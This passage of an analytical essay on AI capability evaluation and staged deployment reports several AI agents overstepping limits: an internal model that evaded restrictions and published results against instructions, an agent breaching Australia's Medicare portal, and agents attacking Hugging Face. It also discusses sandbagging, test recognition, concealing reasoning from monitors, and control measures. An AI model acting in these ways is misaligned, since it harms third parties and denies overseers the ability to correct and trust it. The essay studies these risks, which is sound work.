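- The model can't do any of the tasks *T*₁, …, *T*ₘ, and this will remain true for as long as people use it.
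- Therefore the model will not cause a catastrophe.

The argument is valid, but its weakest premise is that the red team's best efforts match those of everyone who will later use the model. Outsiders can check which tasks the team designed and how it trained the model on them, but not whether the list omits strategies that nobody has thought of yet. The premise could also fail for elicitation, since users may find better ways to get work out of a model. Clymer and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This technique substantially increased what language models could do, so a red team that tested a model before anyone discovered it would have underestimated that model.

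Developers can demonstrate a margin of safety by giving the model easier versions of each dangerous task and finding the hardest one it can do. If it fails even the easy versions, a moderate improvement in methods probably won't make it dangerous. Developers who keep the weights private can also repeat the tests as methods improve and withdraw the model if necessary, but a developer who has released the weights can't recall them.

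Clymer and colleagues think that inability arguments can be very strong for weak systems, such as OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, but are weak for highly capable ones. In their view, a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities, such as copying itself across the internet at a profit. Relying on inability therefore limits how useful a general system can be, though it doesn't limit a narrow system such as AlphaFold in the same way.

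### What a clean test record can prove

Even perfect proxy tasks leave a statistical problem, because a model may fail a hundred times and succeed on the next attempt. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

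*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 100 attempts the bound is 2.95 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. If users made a million attempts, a rate of 2.95 percent would produce about 29,500 successes.

| Attempts in the test, all failures | Highest success rate the test leaves open | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 29,500 |
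| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 99 percent chance of seeing no successes, yet a million attempts would produce about 100. Clymer and colleagues note that car makers have a similar problem, because far more cars are on the road than anyone can thoroughly test. A brake cable that never snaps in testing may snap once the company has sold enough cars, so designers add a backup to prevent one broken cable from causing a crash.

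Counting failures can't by itself establish a very low risk. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1 percent as a possible ceiling on the probability of catastrophe over the whole period of use. If users made a million attempts and any success would be catastrophic, the success rate per attempt could be no higher than about one in a billion. Testers would need to see about three billion failures in a row to demonstrate that. The million attempts are only an illustration, because most users never try to cause a catastrophe and success on a proxy task is not itself one. A margin of safety is more practical, because a model that never gets past the first stage of a task gives testers more reason for confidence than one that always fails at the last stage.

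### A laboratory trial with novices

Models do very well on written tests of biology, so developers can no longer use those tests to show inability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of whether models help people do laboratory work. The trial ran from June to August 2025.

The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. All could use the internet. The 77 people in the AI group could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could not use AI. Everyone received the same goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant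 ones. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it, to about 17 percent. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to succeed. Because so few did, the trial had, by their estimate, only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of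 success.

Other measures point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group did better on 21. A model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

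The trial also shows that ordinary users find elicitation difficult. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and novices could not tell that they were wrong. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. More skilled users might have got much more out of the same models.

The result is good evidence that a high score on a biology quiz doesn't prove a model is dangerous, but poor evidence that models can't help with dangerous work. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, and they tested novices with models that companies have since replaced several times. By September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic was saying that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully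 help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work.

### Tests that models outgrew

In computer security, testers can come much closer to the real task, because they can let an agent attack a realistic network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, allowing each 10 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Increasing the allowance to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. An attacker would need money to do the same, but no extra skill.

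In April 2026 the institute reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders, so this does not prove that the model could take over a well-protected company. The average number of steps completed gave some warning before any model finished, which a pass-or-fail result could not have done. Even ten failures in ten attempts would have been consistent with a success rate of up to 26 percent.

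METR, a research organization that tests what AI agents can do, uses a more general measure called the time horizon. It gives agents mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each one. It then fits a curve to the agents' results. If *t* is the time that people need for a task, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

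A model can complete some tasks longer than its horizon, because the curve has no cut-off. The horizon is therefore not the upper limit that people sometimes take it for. If *β* were 1, for example, a model with a one-hour horizon would still complete 11 percent of the tasks that take a person eight hours. That may be enough for someone who can try many times and keep the best result.

METR's tasks eventually became too easy. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned in May 2026 that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. To estimate a horizon well, testers need tasks that the model often fails. Without them, they know that a model is above some level but not how far above. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* in July 2026 that models had also reached the top of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, and that the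 company was relying on general impressions instead. Harder tests would help, but each one takes longer to build and run, and testers have less time to do so as models improve faster.

### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

AI companies connect test results to decisions through thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, "High" and, above it, "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

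When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it had no definitive proof that the system had reached the High level in biology, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It did the same in February 2026 for the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI now required evidence that a model was not dangerous before leaving out the safeguards, instead of waiting for evidence of danger before applying them.

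In June 2026 OpenAI could still say that its GPT-5.6 models did not reach Critical, the higher capability level, in cybersecurity (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-5.6*). By August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out the critical capability level at this time" for their successor, Astra, and it paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. In September it concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

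OpenAI could be more definite in September because a dangerous ability is much easier to demonstrate than its absence. A single success refutes the claim that a model lacks an ability, however many times the model failed before. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI also tested it on serious flaws that had only recently become public. In those tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a browser with extra protections, where it found new flaws, combined them to escape the browser's isolated environment and ran commands on the computer underneath.

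Astra's release on September 3 shows how far practice had moved from the inability argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore based its case for release on its safeguards and the model's behavior rather than on a lack of dangerous abilities. Supporters of limited AI would say that a developer that can't rule out a catastrophic ability should not release the model, and some would say it should not have built the model.

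Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known types of weapon. CB-2 covers helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. A month later, thezvi's account of Claude Opus 5 reported that Anthropic had concluded Opus 5 had not crossed CB-2 either, because it was about as capable as Mythos 5.

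Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves work, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one. Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an update to its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Companies have good reason to make such changes, since a vague threshold is hard to test. But if a company can change a threshold after building a model, outsiders have little assurance that the model is below it. For limited AI, someone other than the developer would have to set the threshold before training begins.

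### The system cards of November 2026

By November, OpenAI was reporting that a model had reached a threshold in every area its framework tracked. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. In passages quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra, but not Sol, also reaches High for AI self-improvement, the first model OpenAI has released to do so.

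OpenAI's proxy tasks for self-improvement include finding out why a research experiment failed, speeding up a calculation on one of its chips, and cutting the training time of a small language model. The claim about GPT-6.2 Sol is still an inability argument, and an important one for anyone who fears recursive self-improvement. It also suggests that a developer can build a useful model that falls below a chosen threshold in one area. But Sol is at Critical in cybersecurity, so it would not meet a limit that covered hacking.

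In biology, the only remaining claim of inability is that the models are below Critical, and testers have had to invent more demanding proxy tests to support it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one, Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have memorized them, a problem that spoils many older tests. But 21 results are too few to measure small differences between models. In another test, the model carries out laboratory work in a simulation, using harmless organisms as substitutes for dangerous ones.

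Outside testers disagreed about how much the model had improved. According to thezvi, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while two leading experts thought the model weak at devising threats. SecureBio, a group that works on biological risks, found no clear jump in ability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing a version without biological safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. SecureBio had access from October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Eighteen days is enough to run existing tests but leaves little time for fine-tuning or inventing new strategies, the parts of the inability argument that most need outside effort.

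Refusals also complicate developers' own tests. OpenAI counted each refusal by the first Astra as a success, according to the method quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 30, its adjusted score is 70 percent. This gives a cautious upper estimate, but it can make a model look more capable just because it refuses more often. The method also can't correct for deliberately wrong answers.

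### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test might behave differently during it. If it behaves better than usual, testers will overestimate how well it behaves in use. The greater danger for the inability argument is that the model deliberately does worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Its low score would then look the same as one caused by a real inability.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra showed signs of recognizing tests in 41.1 percent of samples when it reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast. The true rate may be higher, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. OpenAI says one of its own measures of how Astra reasons about grading and monitoring counts only the reasoning the model writes out. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor.

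Suppose a model recognizes 41.1 percent of attempts as tests and deliberately fails all of those. Only about 59 of 100 attempts would then measure its ability, and the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate after 100 failures would rise from 3 percent to about 5 percent. That loss would be tolerable. But if the model recognized and deliberately failed every test of a dangerous ability, no number of failures would set a bound. Questions about weapons may be easier to recognize as tests than ordinary work is, so an average recognition rate across all kinds of tests could be misleading.

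OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, but nobody has shown that it does this on its own. After seeing the model's mixed biology results, thezvi suspected that it had recognized the tests and held back. The tests also measured different things, which could explain the differing results.

Developers look for sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a February 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic used another model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of Opus 4.6's dangerous abilities. The method assumes that a model that held back would at least sometimes say so in its reasoning. That assumption has become riskier, since OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating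 information. Anthropic's August report lists two related limitations: models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and they may have stronger hidden abilities.

A model may fail a capability test on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Fine-tuning partly addresses this by training the model directly to succeed at the task, so a model that was only holding back should improve quickly. Fine-tuning may fail if the model can resist the training, but that would require considerable skill. Developers of limited AI could therefore test for the skills that sandbagging requires, such as recognizing a test, planning to fail it and keeping the plan out of the written reasoning. If a model lacks these skills, a failed capability test is much better evidence that it is below the limit.

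## Releasing in steps and learning from each

Testers can't try everything that users will try, and some models recognize tests, so many developers also look for evidence in how people use a released system. In incremental deployment, they release systems in small steps of ability or access, watch what happens, and fix problems before the next step. A developer of limited AI can use this method to approach the chosen limit slowly, and may learn before reaching it that it is too high. But the method doesn't determine where to stop, and its best-known advocates are companies that intend to keep building more capable systems.

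### The case for small steps

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, gives the basic argument for releasing in steps. A company that kept all its systems in the laboratory until it had built AGI would have only "one shot to get it right". Deploying weaker versions first lets a company gain experience and make its mistakes while the stakes are low. A gradual transition also gives people time to see the benefits and dangers for themselves and governments time to regulate. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the harm from deployment, such as empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the good.

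Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI tied the method to a view about how AI progresses. It had once expected a sudden change from systems that solve toy problems to one that transforms the world. On that view, all a company can do is prepare for that change by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. It acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might keep it in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only things the model had designed. All three options involve building the model, so they don't satisfy the restraint claim.

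In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, Karnofsky (2024), who proposed tool AI in 2012, applies the idea of learning in steps to the rules themselves. He points out that nobody may be able to measure how much AI helps weapon makers until systems that clearly help them exist, and that mature risk management could take decades. He would have companies adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them often, as they do with their products. Anyone setting a limit on AI could likewise start with a rough ceiling and correct it, but a company under commercial pressure will find it easier to raise the ceiling than to lower it.

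### From GPT-2 to Astra

OpenAI first tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. Because the company worried about malicious uses, it published only a small version in February, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI's 2025 statement presents the GPT-2 release as the outsized caution of people who expected a sudden jump. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had been involved in the release, accused the company of rewriting its history. He considered the release an early example of incremental deployment. He also thought the new statement tilted the company toward releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Releasing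 in steps leaves open whether a developer needs positive evidence that the next step is safe, or only needs to have seen no harm so far. Small steps are much less cautious if seeing no harm is enough.

OpenAI released GPT-2's weights openly, so it could delay each step of the release but not reverse it. With a private model, OpenAI can also give different people access to different abilities, as it did with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

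OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had to pass an alignment check before its own developers could use it internally. The company also monitored the full course of the model's work, including its written reasoning. Outside experts then tried to get around its safeguards. OpenAI began the general release on September 3, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) had already explained that most customers would not get the model's full hacking ability. That would go first to a small group of testers and then to participants in Daybreak Blue, a program for people who defend computer systems. The company expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first and planned to relax them as it learned more.

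Each stage exposes different faults. Staff can inspect a model closely, but there are few of them and they mostly use it for similar work. Outside testers usually have a few weeks to look for what the developer missed. Customers try far more things and may collectively discover an ability that the company overlooked, which Google DeepMind's researchers consider a particular strength of incremental deployment. If the ability is dangerous, though, customers already have access to it by the time they discover it.

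### A fault that limited use revealed

OpenAI's best example of the method working comes from an internal model that could pursue a task on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and a limited number of staff were using it under supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behavior that the company's tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. It once published results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company.

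OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, since steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

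The replay was small and OpenAI graded it itself, so it is weak evidence that the repair will last. The rest of the case is stronger. Before any customer had the model, limited use exposed a fault that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI could still withdraw the model.

### How small a step has to be

Incremental deployment works only if the steps are small, faults become visible before they become serious, and developers have time to correct them. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) provides a way to make these conditions precise. It discusses an AI whose main goal is to be switched off. People put the off switch behind a barrier that only a worryingly capable AI could get through. A weaker AI can't reach the switch, so it does the work people give it. An AI that is becoming dangerous gets through and turns itself off, which also warns its developers.

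Conitzer describes an AI by a list of its abilities. He assumes that for every dangerous list *c* there is a list *a*, lower in every ability, such that:

- Any AI with at least the abilities *a* can get through the barrier.
- People will at some point try an AI with abilities *b*, where *a* < *b* < *c*, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
- That AI will immediately get through the barrier and press the switch.
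- People will then stop creating stronger AI.

According to his informal theorem, nobody will ever create a dangerous AI if these assumptions hold. To prove this, suppose somebody did create an AI with the dangerous abilities *c*. They must earlier have tried one with abilities *b*, which would have switched itself off. They would have stopped there, so they could not have created *c*.

The same reasoning applies to other warnings. If we replace "presses the switch" with "shows a fault that its developers notice", we get a theory of incremental deployment. Consider a single ability, with faults becoming visible at level *a* and catastrophe becoming possible at level *c*. Suppose each new system is *s* higher than the last. A developer who has seen no fault is still below *a*, so the next system will be below *a* + *s*. It is certain to stay below *c* if

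*s* ≤ *c* − *a*.

If faults appear at 60 on some scale and catastrophe becomes possible at 80, a developer gets a warning by moving from 55 to 70, but not by moving straight to 85. How small a step must be therefore depends on the gap between those two points, and if they coincide, no step is small enough. Nobody knows either point in advance, so a cautious developer has to take steps much smaller than its best estimate of the gap.

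Conitzer calls his assumptions "rather strong" and says he listed them to show how hard a foolproof design would be. The last one is the most demanding for companies. He expects that after a shutdown, developers would be tempted to make the barrier a little harder and turn the AI back on. He would accept this if they had first studied the event and learned something that justified going on. Otherwise they would defeat the purpose of the warning, and sooner or later a dangerous ability that nobody anticipated would appear. OpenAI did study the failures of its long-running model before restoring access, but it repaired the model and continued, so the theorem offers it no assurance. The theorem fits limited AI better, because supporters of limited AI want developers to treat a serious warning as a reason to stop.

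### Whether progress is smooth enough

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will rise fairly smoothly and predictably as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. If this is right, developers can extrapolate from existing models and prepare for the next few abilities rather than for an arbitrarily powerful AI. The researchers can tolerate occasional surprises as long as no model goes from incapable to reliable in one jump, the surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and each affects only a narrow ability. They reason that a model with one new strength will usually lack something else that a dangerous task requires.

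Results on broad measures of ability support them. One study they cite predicted combined benchmark scores to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. Another used models trained with a twentieth of the computing power to predict the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. But a prediction that is off by 20 points may be off by the whole distance between *a* and *c*.

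Performance on single tasks is less predictable, though the researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step. GPT-3 did so on a set of arithmetic word problems, after its developers had increased computing power more than tenfold. Some sudden jumps result from the scoring. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, scores may stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply, even though the model has been getting each part of the answer right more and more often. The researchers admit that this may be little comfort, because people often care about the complete task. An almost correct attack on a computer system still fails, so steady improvement in its parts can look sudden to the victim.

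They also worry about models already in use. If someone outside the company finds a much better way to get work out of one, *F* rises, perhaps by more than *c* − *a*, even though the developer has taken no step.

A sudden jump in a single skill such as hacking could also be harmful, because an agent that becomes much better at hacking needs only a computer and a network connection to do damage. Continuity in general ability is therefore good evidence against a sudden superintelligence, but weaker evidence that people will notice each dangerous skill in time.

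### Whether there is time to correct

Smooth progress can still be fast, and Google DeepMind's assumption doesn't specify how quickly ability will rise from one month to the next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticized in 2012 under its earlier name, found the word "continuous" confusing when OpenAI used it. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI asked the company to be clearer about how quickly it expects AGI and to take responsibility for proving the assumptions behind its plan.

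Let *D* be the time before a developer learns of a fault, *C* the time needed to correct it, and *I* the time until the next more capable system. The lesson arrives soon enough only if

*D* + *C* ≤ *I*.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as June 18 and said OpenAI told the government on September 10, a delay of 84 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the documents the government later presented to parliament, which provide the rest of the timeline.

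| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since June 18 |
|---|---|---|
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 55 |
| September 3 | OpenAI begins the general release of Astra | 77 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| September 11 | Agency staff read the email | 85 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 89 |

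June 18 is the American date. It was already early on June 19 in Australia, so the delay is a day shorter if we use one time zone throughout.

The leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, had been changing about every seven weeks. At that rate, one or two new models would have taken the lead in the 84 days before the victim knew that anything was wrong. The index covers every company, so seven weeks isn't the interval between one developer's own models. But OpenAI itself released a much more capable model a week before it told Australia about the breach.

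OpenAI knew about the breach before the Australians did and could apply the lesson to Astra from August. But it may have taken up to eight weeks to find the breach, and did so only by reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The government's own systems had not detected it. Albanese called the delay unacceptable and ordered a review that would also look into the government's failure to detect the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*).

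The harm in this case was small. The portal held combined statistics rather than patients' records, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen personal information. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, nevertheless called it "a significant escalation in seriousness" compared with earlier incidents. Advocates of incremental deployment hope that faults will appear while they are still minor, as this one did, but they also need somebody to notice them.

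Faster progress would make the timing harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses a simple model of what might happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed the same. If *A* measures how efficient the software is, then

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*γ*,

where *k* is a constant and *γ* depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Solving the equation shows that each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *γ*) times as long as the one before. When *γ* is greater than 1, the doublings keep getting shorter. With *γ* at 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next ones take about 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. Progress never jumps, but by the sixth doubling a developer that needs 84 days to report a fault is too slow.

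It is uncertain whether *γ* exceeds 1, which happens exactly when a ratio called the returns to research exceeds 1. Researchers estimate this ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the middle estimate was above 1, but not by enough to rule out chance. The model also ignores the experiments that AI research needs, which would slow the research down. Google DeepMind's researchers consider rapid acceleration plausible enough to plan for, and conclude that developers will have to use AI to speed up safety work as well. That would shorten *D* and *C* if developers can trust the AI that does the work.

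### Whether good behavior carries over to stronger systems

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weak AI systems can prepare anyone for very strong ones. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online supplement to their book, divides the development of AI at the point where it becomes able to kill everyone. Developers can only test their methods before that point, but the methods have to work after it, when no one would survive a failure.

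Yudkowsky and Soares compare learning from stepwise releases to choosing a dictator. You could let your co-worker Bob play dictator of your town for a while to see whether he abuses the role, but he knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. His good conduct is therefore weak evidence of what he would do with a real army. Developers might instead convince a weak AI that it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI dumb enough to be fooled is a different AI from one that can build a weapon or an escape route and understand it in detail.

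Extensive successful testing doesn't reassure them either. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, but it fails near the speed of light, and one of the few early signs of this was a slight anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who refused to approve a high-speed space mission because of that anomaly would have been right, even though the decision would have seemed absurd.

Several researchers argue that this underrates what developers can learn along the way. Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collected their replies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Carlsmith adds that developers still learn from failures that don't kill everyone, and might catch an AI attempting to take over. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people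 before they are good at it. In the theorem's terms, he expects *a* to be well below *c* for deception.

Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he doubts people can learn enough from weak systems, but had never denied that they can learn something. A critic in the same discussion replied that the disagreement is then about how much people can learn, and that we can't use historical analogies to estimate how much will carry over from one AI to the next. I agree about the analogies, but Christiano and Marks don't have a measurement of this either.

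OpenAI's experience with its long-running model gives each side some support. Earlier models had stayed within their restrictions partly because they gave up easily, and their good behavior did not carry over to a more persistent model. Yudkowsky and Soares predict this kind of failure. But OpenAI noticed the change during limited use and could still correct it, as Christiano and Marks would expect.

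*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp threshold between AI that is not superintelligent and AI that is. Without one, developers would only need the lessons from each system to hold for the slightly stronger one that follows. But smooth growth in ability can still produce a sudden change in what an AI can do without being stopped. A burglar who gets a little better at picking locks every month will eventually be able to enter a house that he couldn't enter the month before.

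Small steps don't reduce the total risk by themselves. Suppose one large jump has a 10 percent chance of producing a fatal failure. If a developer divides it into ten steps, each with an independent 1 percent chance, the total chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. Small steps help when failures are mild enough to survive and visible enough to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore strongest against a company that plans to reach superintelligence in small steps, because it can't count on surviving a failure in the last ones. The argument is much weaker against using small steps below a capability ceiling, and it gives developers a reason to set one.

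### Harm before release

Testing can itself cause harm, though plans for a staged release often treat it as the safe part. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, reaching some of its internal data and downloading private code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it within two days, but at first did not know who was responsible. About ten days after the intrusion began, OpenAI confirmed that its models were behind it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

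OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. The unreleased models had less protection than the released ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal use and on its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

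Axios reported that OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack. The Medicare breach, about three weeks earlier, also involved an internal agent without the usual public safeguards. If somebody had noticed the breach that day, OpenAI could have tightened its controls before the larger attack. In both cases faults appeared before they became serious, as releasing in steps requires, but the company did not act on them in time.

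Defenders of incremental deployment can reply that developers should start taking small steps earlier, during training. OpenAI moved in this direction by pausing some training for two weeks, isolating its test environments more strictly, and extending monitoring to all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would cut *D* from weeks to about an hour, though only for faults that the monitor recognizes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

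The company also built a test from the incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The improvement is encouraging, but Astra often recognizes tests, so its record in real work will be more informative.

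Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. A developer of limited AI can't avoid it by promising to withhold dangerous models from the public. The developer has to keep the first training runs and tests small and well isolated, and give a new model tools and network access only after establishing how the model behaves without them.

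## Keeping a released system within its limit

A system released below its limit may later exceed it, even if nobody builds a new model. People can connect the system to better software, let it use more computation on each answer, train it further, or combine it with other systems. The developer therefore has to leave room below the limit for improvements that other people will make, and needs some way to respond if those improvements are larger than expected.

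### One model, two scores

The software around a model is called its harness. It gives the model tools and controls what the model can remember from one step to the next and when it may try again. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can matter. The test consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

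On the day OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. Its best score rose to 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

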